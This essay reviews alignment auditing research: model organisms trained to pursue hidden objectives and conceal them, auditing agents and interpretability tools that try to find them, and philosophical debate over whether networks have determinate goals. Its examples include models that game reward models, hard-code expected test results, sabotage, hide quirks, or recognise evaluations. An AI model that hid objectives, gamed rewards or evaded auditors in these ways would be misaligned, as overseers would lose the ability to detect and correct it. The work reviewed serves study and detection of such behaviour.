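Researchers can test what the coin agent is pursuing by moving the coin and watching what the agent does. A proposed goal for a large language model is much harder to check, because nobody has a full list of the things the model might be pursuing. Auditing games provide a known answer to check against. One group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden objective or odd behaviour (a quirk), and often trains the model not to admit to it. They call the result a model organism, after the animals biologists breed for experiments. Other investigators, who don't know what the first group planted, then try to find it.

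### A model that pleases its graders

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known of these games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, which are networks that rate a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, describes how this worked for a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The model first trained on synthetic documents about an invented research paper, attributed to a group at Oxford, that listed 52 preferences all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as disfavoring advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the 52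 and to hide that it was doing so.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found its objective. Inspecting sparse autoencoder features was one of several techniques used in the game, according to *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026). Another was to make the model write the user's next message, since a model that has learned to keep a secret as the assistant may still reveal it in another role. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that success at this task in earlier work depended crucially on access to the training data, so we can't credit it to the features alone.

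*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. A single agent solved the game 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents run in parallel raised this to 42%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that such agents could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the Oxford paper. The successful autoencoder may therefore have worked as a complicated search engine for training documents that pointed to the objective. If so, it revealed what was in the model's training data, which is only a correlate of the objective.

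### Fifty-six hidden behaviours

One model organism isn't enough to tell which methods work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and scepticism about AI regulation. For each behaviour, they trained two models on example conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour. In each pair, they trained one model more strongly than the other not to confess.

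An AI agent then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were behavioural. They had a second model write many varied prompts and showed the agent all the results. One of these tools, which made the investigated model continue raw text outside its usual chat format, raised the success rate to 58.0%.

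Tools that read or changed the model's internal states did less well. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by about 3.5 percentage points. Steering the model towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%, because the steered model often confessed to faults it didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

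Internal tools clearly helped in some cases, though the averages don't show it. On one version of the model that is sceptical about AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoder features, several of which concerned AI governance. But no internal tool helped with a model that gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, plausibly because the feature readings came from 50 generic prompts, and a state that responds to Anthropic researchers needn't be active when none is present. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

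Some tools produced the right evidence without helping the investigating agent. Sheshadri and colleagues measured this by running each tool without the agent and asking a judge who knew the answer whether the output would identify the behaviour. For a model that cheats on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent saw these features but asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. An interpretability result that looks convincing to someone who knows the answer may therefore be of little use in a real audit, where the investigator has to guess which of many features matters.

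The scoring was also generous, because the investigating agent made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any of them was right. An investigator of the coin agent could list COIN, EXIT and COIN-OR-EXIT and be sure of success without having distinguished between them. AuditBench therefore measures whether an investigator can include the right answer in a shortlist. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the investigator has ruled out accidental correlates.

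The agent also knew that there was something to find. A real auditor doesn't know this, and so needs a method that doesn't flag harmless models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models in its test. A human working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two benign ones. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their goal, so this was an easier task than finding a hidden objective.

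### The same behaviour with different traces

If two models show the same quirk equally often but an internal method can identify it in only one of them, the method's success must depend on something besides the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues tested this with 61 model organisms built from two small language models (about a billion parameters each). They used three harmless quirks: treating eight false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and mentioning submarines in any military context.

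They instilled each quirk in seven ways. The most realistic was to repeat a late stage of the model's original training with the quirk included in the data. The other six fine-tuned a finished model on example conversations, on documents, or on pairs of answers with the preferred one marked, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. They adjusted the training so that the seven versions showed a quirk at nearly the same rate, mostly within 6 percentage points of the most realistic version. They also checked that the models' ordinary answers on other subjects revealed little about the quirk, and excluded from the main results a group of submarine models whose answers revealed too much.

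One method they tested was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. Its developers train it on activations whose content they know from the surrounding text, and hope it will generalise to activations whose content they don't know. In this test, an investigator had to name the quirk from the oracle's answers about prompts unrelated to the quirk. For some quirks, the success rate varied widely with the method used to train the quirk into the model, and the most realistic method usually produced one of the two versions whose quirk was hardest to identify. Repeating the cake experiment with the training data in a different order made little difference, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the variation.

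The largest drop came from distillation, in which a fresh model learns from another model's answers. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 such students, always using a different base model from the teacher's. Students whose teachers had learned the quirk through training showed it about as often as the teachers did, but the oracle method identified it in 16.3% of cases, compared with 41.1% for the original organisms. The rate was 5.6% for students of teachers trained on pairs of answers.

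In a typical model organism, narrow fine-tuning is an accidental correlate of the quirk, because the two always occur together, like the coin and the exit. A detector tested only on such models might respond to the quirk or to traces left by fine-tuning on a narrow set of unusual text. The distilled students come close to separating the quirk from those traces, because they have the quirk but never trained on the text that gave it to their teachers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of that text may be partly why ordinary model organisms are easy to interpret.

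The result doesn't prove this, since a student might store the quirk in a less readable form for some other reason. Mixing in unrelated data, which should dilute the traces, also had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons, it lowered the oracle method's accuracy twice, raised it twice and left it about the same four times. A more direct test would be to fine-tune a model on just as many documents about Italian food without changing its preferences. If the oracle still reported a preference for Italian food, it would be detecting the subject of the training data.

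The strongest results in the study came from comparing a model's activations with those of its predecessor, which lacked the quirk. Correlation within a single model can't reveal the coin agent's goal feature, G, because G is constant, but G would appear in the difference between an agent with the goal and an otherwise identical agent without it. Everything else that the training changed would also appear in that difference. Szablewski and colleagues add that many frontier models have no natural predecessor to compare against.

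### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the natural language autoencoder, a method that needs neither a reference model nor a prepared list of questions. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of a word and generates an English description of it. The second, the reconstructor, estimates h from that description alone. Both are trained to reduce the squared distance between h and the estimate, ĥ. The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a closer estimate.

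The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and a score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. The verbaliser wrote nonsense without preparation, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read each passage. They also added a penalty that helps keep the descriptions readable.

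This method has particular trouble detecting a constant goal. If G is equally active in every case, the reconstructor can include it in every estimate whether or not the verbaliser mentions it, so mentioning it doesn't improve the estimate. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar effect. The experimenters added a sentence to each of Claude's starting summaries saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbaliser learned to repeat the sentence, then dropped it within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. The experimenters took this as a sign of robustness, because the model under study did not have this goal. But if the model had always had the goal, the sentence would have been just as useless for telling one activation from another.

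A goal is easier to find when its traces appear only some of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used only general text to train an autoencoder for the model that pleases reward models. An auditing agent using this autoencoder could identify the cause of the model's odd behaviour without access to the training data. Typically, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found descriptions that linked this to known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoder features revealed individual biases, such as the one for chocolate, but not what connected them.

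The verbaliser may instead have supplied the connection to reward models from its own memory. It began as a copy of the model organism, so it too had learned about the Oxford paper and could have drawn on it when given an activation about chocolate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a verbaliser could infer more than the activation contains. However, descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned specific biases but not reward models. This is some evidence against the explanation, because a verbaliser working from memory should have been able to supply the link there too. A more direct check would be to give the verbaliser activations from an ordinary version of Haiku 3.5 as it writes a chocolate recipe. If the descriptions still mentioned reward models, the connection would be coming from the verbaliser.

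### An edited explanation

The developers also tested whether changing a description could change behaviour. In one toy example, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even numbers, then a user request for a random odd number. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The autoencoder's descriptions did mention the reward, along with a suspicion that this might be an alignment test.

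The researchers took the descriptions of one activation, at the end of the formula, and changed references to reward into references to penalty. They then computed

Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description),

where AR is the reconstructor. Adding a scaled average of these differences to the original activation made the model much more likely to give an odd number, and had a stronger effect than a random vector did. The edit changed only whether the model associated even numbers with reward or penalty, so its effect was probably not just to make certain words more likely. But the example is brittle. The model's choice between odd and even depends on small details of the prompt, and the experiment doesn't appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

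Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the situation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a weaker reading, in which the model responded to Δ as it would have to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. The experiment shows that the state affects the choice, but the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition to answer a certain way.

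Even if the edit changed a belief, the model's goal is still unknown, as it was when experimenters changed where the cheese appeared to be in a maze. The model may want reward, or it may treat the system prompt as a sign of what its developers want and try to comply. Either goal would produce even numbers before the edit and odd numbers after it. To tell the two apart, a researcher could test a case where the model believes that even numbers earn reward but its developers have clearly asked for odd ones.

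### Can a description identify a state without explaining it?

Šekrst and Geld's main objection is that reconstruction tests the wrong thing. They imagine a description saying that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and reflects the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words to identify the activation. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim, for example that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score only if the new words moved the reconstruction further from the original activation. A good score therefore shows that the description identifies the state, but the description may still be wrong about what the state does.

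Suppose, for example, a verbaliser describes F in the coin agent as "the end of the level is in view, and the agent wants the coin there". The phrase about the end of the level is enough to recover F's activity in any training scene, so changing "coin" to "exit" would change the agent's supposed goal without necessarily making the reconstruction worse.

Šekrst and Geld connect their objection to the disjunction problem. If a state is active whenever a prompt mentions Dallas, Houston or El Paso, it might stand for Texas, for those three cities or for large cities in the southern United States. The verbaliser's description also has several causes, including the activation, the verbaliser's fixed prompt and the summaries it was trained on. Even if an activation helped to produce a sentence, the sentence may not be about that activation.

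*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much reconstruction depends on the truth of an autoencoder's claims. Two autoencoders were trained using Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, one in the usual way and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods. The ordinary one explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, although 99.3% of the second one's claims about the text were still implausible at the end of training. The plausible share of the ordinary autoencoder's claims also fell during reinforcement learning, from 21% to 7.6%.

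This strongly supports Šekrst and Geld's point that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. But it doesn't show that the false statements were responsible for the good reconstruction. Even when Claude made things up, it nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and an autoencoder trained from only the part of the summaries about that word explained 67% of the variance. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 was also more accurate than those for the small model. About 64% of its claims about a passage's themes were plausible, but only 24% of its claims about details were.

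The developers report similar problems and don't treat reconstruction as proof. They advise reading the descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring words, and checking the resulting hypotheses by other means. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French did little harm to reconstruction, so the verbaliser was probably not using a private code. Deleting individual true claims about the text damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was noisy. Šekrst and Geld point out that this test covered only claims about the text, not claims about the model's thinking.

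Some other checks are more persuasive. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from very slight cues that the user's first language was not English. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples. This is good evidence because the search could have found none.

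They also tested whether the descriptions could reveal that a model suspects it is being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts had descriptions that referred to a test, and in 7 of those 10 the model itself never mentioned a test. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards awareness of testing, fell when they steered it away, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. In a sample of 50 ordinary coding conversations, the method flagged only two, both about designing evaluations.

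Šekrst and Geld accept that some state distinguishes evaluations from ordinary use, but argue that it could represent how artificial a prompt looks rather than a belief about being tested. The developers also examined real conversations flagged for harmful content or attempts to get round the model's safeguards. These conversations can look like safety tests, yet the rate there was low, which partly answers the objection. A more decisive test would compare artificial-looking prompts from real users with realistic prompts in an evaluation that the model has some other reason to recognise.

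According to Šekrst and Geld, independent checks are least available where they matter most, in production models that might have a hidden objective, because nobody planted a known objective to check against. They propose that researchers use interventions to test a sample of the claims about what states do, report such claims separately from words that only identify a state, and require stronger evidence when a mistake would have serious consequences. The first proposal seems practical, because researchers can already use the reconstructor to turn an edited claim into an intervention, but it would still be hard to tell a changed goal from a changed belief.

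### Is the planted quirk a goal?

Researchers know what data they used to train a model organism, but not necessarily what the model learned from it. The coin agent's developers were in the same position, since they knew what they had rewarded but could not infer the agent's goal from that alone. A planted objective can misgeneralise too, and an auditor who reported the goal the model had learned might then be marked wrong because it didn't match the planted one.

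Many planted quirks aren't goals. The cake models have false beliefs, and one of the AuditBench models gets peppier as a conversation goes on. The AuditBench models also run with a system prompt that identifies them as PRISM-4, a fictional AI system, and half of them learned their behaviour from documents about PRISM-4. They may be playing a character they have learned about. Finding such a quirk is useful practice for an auditor, but weak evidence that the same method would find an objective that a model pursues by any available means.

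The model that pleases reward models is a better candidate, because one objective, getting high scores, would explain 47 otherwise unrelated habits. Its later training left out five other biases, which it learned about only from the documents, and these can be used to test the explanation. If the model has that objective, it should act on these five as well, whereas 47 separate habits would give it no particular reason to. However, it might also act on them because the documents taught it to predict such behaviour from models like itself.

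In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' version of the game, the auditing agent didn't have to settle this question. Its report counted as a success if it showed that the model knew of its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. A model that had read the same documents but tried to avoid exploiting the biases could hold the same belief.

Separating cases could help to distinguish a goal from a habit in several of these models:

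| Planted behaviour | Separating case | If it is a goal | If it is a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds chocolate to recipes to please reward models | The model learns that reward models now dislike chocolate | Leaves it out | Keeps adding it |
| Is sceptical about AI regulation | A bill would repeal existing AI rules | Supports the bill | Is sceptical about the bill |
| Favours Italian dishes | A contrary user will order Italian food only if the model recommends something else | Recommends something else | Recommends Italian food |
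| Tries to make users emotionally attached | Warmth puts this user off | Becomes more reserved | Stays warm |

The results would need careful interpretation, because a model with the goal may not be capable enough to work out an indirect way to achieve it. A small model might have the goal of getting the contrary user to eat Italian food and still recommend lasagne. But if researchers could train two models that behave alike in ordinary conversations and differently in cases like these, they could check whether an internal detector distinguishes the model with the goal from the one with the habit.

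## Can any goal be read into any network?

Anyone who searches a model for its goal assumes that there is a fact about what that goal is. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an argument that threatens this assumption. He was arguing against functionalism, the view that having a mind consists in having the right functional organisation. He claimed that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for which state follows which. If so, as *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* points out, a human and a rock have the same functional organisation, and one brain has infinitely many organisations at once. A network would likewise have every goal we could write into an automaton.

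### A rock that looks for coins

Suppose an automaton has four states, LOOK, RUN, TOUCH and TURN BACK. LOOK leads to RUN, RUN to TOUCH, and TOUCH to LOOK again. TURN BACK, which the machine does after missing a coin, leads to RUN. If the machine starts in LOOK, it never enters TURN BACK, and its first five states are LOOK, RUN, TOUCH, LOOK and RUN.

Suppose a rock warms in the sun from 10 °C to 14 °C, one degree a minute. We define LOOK as "10 or 13 degrees", RUN as "11 or 14 degrees" and TOUCH as "12 degrees". The rock then follows the automaton's rule at every step. This is the same trick as reading HORSE as "horse or cow at night", because we chose the disjunctions after seeing what happened.

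Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that a system implements an automaton only if the mapping also holds for states that did not occur. The rock fails this test. If a cloud had covered the sun in the third minute, the rock might have stayed at 12 °C, and TOUCH would have led to TOUCH. No temperature corresponds to TURN BACK. This omission is serious when we attribute a goal, because much of what we want to know is what the system would do after missing the coin.

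However, Chalmers also showed that this requirement is not enough for automata without inputs. Suppose we have a clock that never fails and a dial that stays where we set it, and we define the automaton's states by the dial setting and the minute:

| Minute | Rock alone | Clock, dial at 1 | Clock, dial at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 °C: LOOK | LOOK | TURN BACK |
| 2 | 11 °C: RUN | RUN | RUN |
| 3 | 12 °C: TOUCH | TOUCH | TOUCH |
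| 4 | 13 °C: LOOK | LOOK | LOOK |
| 5 | 14 °C: RUN | RUN | RUN |

Now all four states occur under one setting or the other, and each would always lead to the right successor, because the clock advances whatever else happens. But the clock isn't looking for coins either, so Chalmers asked for more structure. In his combinatorial state automaton, each state has several components. The physical system must have a separate part for each component, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. Once we add inputs, such as the position of a coin, the clock fails because moving the coin doesn't affect it.

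A trained network has inputs, many parts and dense causal connections between them, so this stricter standard may not rule out unwanted readings of it.

### Aligning a network with an algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use causal abstraction to make Chalmers's standard precise. A researcher writes down a candidate algorithm, pairs each of its variables with part of the network, and checks whether intervening on a variable has the same effect as intervening on its paired part.

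Their main example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does, and outputs "yes" if the variables have the same value.

Suppose the network sees two squares, then a triangle and a circle. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". The researcher then replaces the activations that correspond to the first variable with those from another run, in which the first pair doesn't match. In the algorithm, both variables are now "different", so the answer becomes "yes". The network passes if its answer also becomes "yes". Its interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests it passes. Guessing would score about 50% here.

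Trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons, so the researcher first redescribes the activations h with a reversible function φ, the alignment map. The edited activations are

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h), with the variable's coordinates copied from φ(h_source)),

where h_source comes from the other run. A linear map only turns the axes, while a non-linear one can also bend the space. Researchers find φ by gradient descent, adjusting it until the network passes as many tests as possible. For a network trained on the pairs task, Geiger and colleagues report that no grouping of neurons matched the algorithm, but a rotation did.

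### What unrestricted alignments allow

Causal abstraction itself puts no limit on φ. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit a network implements every algorithm for its task, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are;
- different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input;
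- in every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output;
- the algorithm's variables fit into the network in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer;
- the network performs the task correctly.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. They also checked 1,280,000 inputs to a small trained network and found no two with the same activations.

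The proof relies on each layer preserving the whole input, so any variable the algorithm computes is a function of that layer's activations. The map φ can put the variable's value in its own coordinate and keep everything else in the spare ones. Some pattern of activations produces the answer the algorithm gives after a swap, and we can choose φ so that φ⁻¹ maps the swapped coordinates to that pattern. Choosing φ this way requires complete knowledge of the network, and Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting.

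Because of the fifth condition, the theorem doesn't let us read just any goal into any network. We can treat COIN, EXIT and COIN-OR-EXIT as three programs for choosing moves. In the training levels, all three choose the same moves as the coin agent, so if the other conditions hold, the agent implements all of them. If we add levels with the coin away from the exit, an agent that always runs to the exit no longer behaves like COIN, so the theorem doesn't apply to that agent and COIN.

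A program whose goal is to get coins, with the false belief that every exit has one, makes the same moves in every level as a program whose goal is to reach exits. With no restriction on φ, the same agent implements both programs.

The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues gave Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The candidate algorithm finds the repeated name and outputs the other one. With non-linear maps, randomly initialised models of every size matched the algorithm in 100% of tests. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most complex map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training. On the pairs task,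 a random network passed over 80% of tests.

A random network can pass the test because researchers judge its answer after the trained map has rewritten its activations, so the map can supply a computation that the network lacks. Researchers had the same worry about powerful probes, and this result shows that intervening on a network doesn't remove it.

In practice, the maps could not fit every algorithm to the network. One candidate algorithm for the pairs task stores the first object unchanged and does all the comparing afterwards. No map raised its accuracy much above 50% on new inputs. A non-linear map trained on only 1,000 examples passed over 99% of the tests on those same examples, so it could memorise an alignment that did not work on new inputs.

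### Which alignments should count?

One remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the language-model experiments, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, as it should if the method detects something in the model. But networks don't have to store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols by storing each symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's size. They know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, though researchers who look only for linearly stored variables are unlikely to find one. Linear maps also don't fully solve the problem, since some scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

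Another remedy is to prefer simple maps. As training went on, simpler and simpler maps were enough to match the language model with the algorithm, so the complexity needed does seem to reflect what the model has learned. But we also need a way to weigh simplicity against accuracy. If a rotation passes 85% of tests for EXIT and a slightly curved map passes 95% for COIN, the theory of causal abstraction gives us no basis for choosing between them. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they don't think anyone has a principled solution.

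The most promising remedy is to test the alignment on cases unlike those used to find it. In the main language-model experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find an alignment for the random model. The fully trained model still passed every test with a non-linear map, and did reasonably well with a linear one. This is strong evidence that the two cases differ, and that the random model's perfect score depended on familiar names. But as with probes, new cases rule out only the correlates that they separate from the goal. An alignment between the coin agent and COIN could hold for new wall colours and still fail when somebody moves the coin.

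Geiger and colleagues also think generalisation is what matters, but they draw a different distinction. They accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map aligns with it, but deny that every such algorithm is a good explanation. As an example, they describe a circuit for the pairs task that has a variable for whether the first pair matches and another for the final answer, but none for the second pair. The missing variable can be recovered from the other two, because the second pair matches exactly when they agree. Under a liberal standard, the circuit therefore implements the algorithm with two separate comparisons. But to change the first comparison alone, we have to rewire the way the circuit computes its answer. We would have little reason to expect this circuit to work on arrows instead of faces, whereas a system that really compared each pair might only need to recognise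 the arrows.

Geiger and colleagues also raise a problem about misrepresentation. Suppose a network follows the two-comparison algorithm except that it treats one particular mismatched pair as a match. We would naturally call this a mistake, but a second algorithm with that exception built in would fit the network perfectly. If we always choose the algorithm that fits best, the network can never be wrong. This is the disjunction problem again, with algorithms in place of causes. To say that the network made a mistake, we need some reason to prefer the algorithm that fits slightly worse. Geiger and colleagues suggest that it might be simpler, or that the larger system might treat the odd answer as an error and tend to correct it. In the coin agent, we could look for such a correction when F fires at a coin against a tall wall. Later layers might cancel the signal once the agent gets closer.

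### Many explanations of one small network

Ambiguity can also arise without complicated maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found plenty of it in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively, even though they considered only groups of neurons and did not redescribe the activations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

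They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR on their own with the rest removed. They found 85 circuits with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. An interpretation assigns a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron. They then worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

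Many of these explanations differ only in where they locate the same algorithm. That would matter for editing the network, but not for identifying its goal. More troublingly, two different algorithms both passed every test.

XOR is an unusually easy target because an explanation has to fit only four possible inputs. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. The researchers also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. These results don't show how many explanations a large language model would have, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who assumes there is just one.

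Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation of a network needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. We could likewise accept several good explanations of a network, as long as they help us predict and control it.

This seems right for XOR, where the explanations must predict the same output for each of the four inputs. It is less reassuring for COIN and EXIT, which make the same predictions only until the coin moves.

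### Is there an objective fact about goals?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think the problem lies with goals themselves. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that trying to do so shows only how well a system fits the framework we chose to describe it. They give three arguments that bear on looking for goals inside a network.

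The first concerns granularity. A mouse runs through a maze and eats some cheese. Its goal might have been that piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese right now, or an end to its hunger. We can always add another condition to our description of the goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell whether the longer description is better.

They are right that we will never finish the list, but we can still rule goals out. Somebody can be taller than 150 cm even though we can't state their height to infinitely many decimal places. Similarly, if an agent runs past a thousand coins that it has plainly registered, we can reject COIN without deciding whether its goal is to reach the exit, to reach it before time runs out or to reach it by the shortest route. Where one of those differences matters, we can build a level to test it.

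The second argument is multiple realisability, the idea that different systems can implement the same goal in entirely different ways. A probe that recognises a goal in one network may be useless in another, and even a single network might have several mechanisms for pursuing the same goal. This is a good reason to distrust a detector that worked only on the systems used to build it, but a weaker reason to doubt the findings of a detailed study of one agent, which don't depend on other agents encoding the goal in the same way.

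The third argument, externalism, is that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse could be searching for cheese but be aware only of searching for something yellow. If so, inspecting its brain would not reveal that its goal was cheese.

But the narrower description predicts the mouse's behaviour better, as it does for the kimu, the imaginary creatures that would run to a red flag. Someone who found the goal "something yellow" inside the mouse could predict that it would run to a yellow sponge.

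### A thousand classifiers and a mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard support the second argument with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clouds of points, but the clouds' centres and spreads differed between the tasks. They then tested whether linear and non-linear probes could identify each network's task from its raw weights. With enough networks to give a reliable result, neither kind of probe did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

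The result doesn't support a conclusion that broad. A network's weights determine everything it does, so if the two tasks need different dividing lines, the weights contain the answer. We could find it by running each network on points from both tasks and checking which task's points it sorts more accurately. If one line works for both tasks, a network that has learned it contains nothing a probe could use to tell the tasks apart. The probe might also have performed at chance because it was poorly suited to reading weights, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge. For example, we can reorder the neurons in a network's hidden layer without changing its behaviour, and ten neurons have 3,628,800 possible orders, each giving a different list of weights.

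The classifiers also only sort points. They don't choose actions to bring about an outcome, so they have tasks but not goals in the sense that matters for the coin agent. Most researchers looking for goals use the activations of a single system that they can test. The experiment is more relevant to someone who hopes to train a universal goal detector on many models and apply it to a new one.

Rajcic and Søgaard also cite El-Gaby and colleagues (2024), who found neurons in mice that encode progress towards a goal. On Rajcic and Søgaard's reading, the mice learn the structure of a task and track how far through it they are, and the same code serves for several possible outcomes. A mouse could therefore reach a goal without having any state that represents it. If AI agents work like this, a researcher may be looking for a "coin" or "exit" state that drives behaviour when no such state exists.

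A progress signal could still help identify the goal. Suppose a feature P in the coin agent rises steadily from 0 at the start of a level to 1 at the end. Its value alone doesn't identify the goal, since an agent could be 60% of the way to anything. But we can move the coin to the middle of the level and see where P reaches 1. If it reaches 1 at the coin, the agent treats the coin as the end. If P is only about 0.5 at the coin and reaches 1 at the wall, the agent treats the wall as the end. The critic in the original CoinRun agent gave a similar clue.

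### Goals as good predictions

Rajcic and Søgaard draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose view is a form of interpretivism. For an interpretivist, a system has a goal if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as having that goal, even if no separate state inside it represents the goal. We take this "intentional stance" towards systems that are too complicated to predict from their physics or design. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that several interpretations may be equally valid, each in its own context, and that we must therefore give up on objective measurement.

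An interpretivist doesn't have to accept that inference. We choose which interpretation to try, but the system's behavior determines whether it predicts correctly. When the coin has moved, we can predict where the coin agent will go by assuming it wants the exit, but not by assuming it wants the coin. The rock fails the same test, because we have to record its temperature before we can describe it as looking for coins, and the description doesn't help us predict what it will do next.

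If interpretivism is right and having a goal consists in being predictable in a certain way, the internal feature F can't be the goal, but it can still be evidence about how the agent would act in levels that nobody has built. Unrestricted alignments left open whether an agent wants exits or wants coins but always believes they are at exits. For an interpretivist who looks only at behaviour, there is no further fact about which of these is true.

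Many philosophers would disagree, because they think that beliefs and desires are internal states that cause actions. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the search for goals inside networks fits this view better than it fits Dennett's. On the causal view, the two agents could differ internally even if they always behaved the same way. For instance, one might have a separate state that registers where the coin is and that other parts of the network also use. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal. A researcher could disturb a suspected goal state and see whether the network restores it.

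Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that interpretability researchers should explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be cooler. His central challenge is "thought logging", building a system that records all of an AI system's relevant attitudes over time. He assesses probes, sparse autoencoders and chain-of-thought methods as ways of doing this, along with philosophical theories of what mental states are about.

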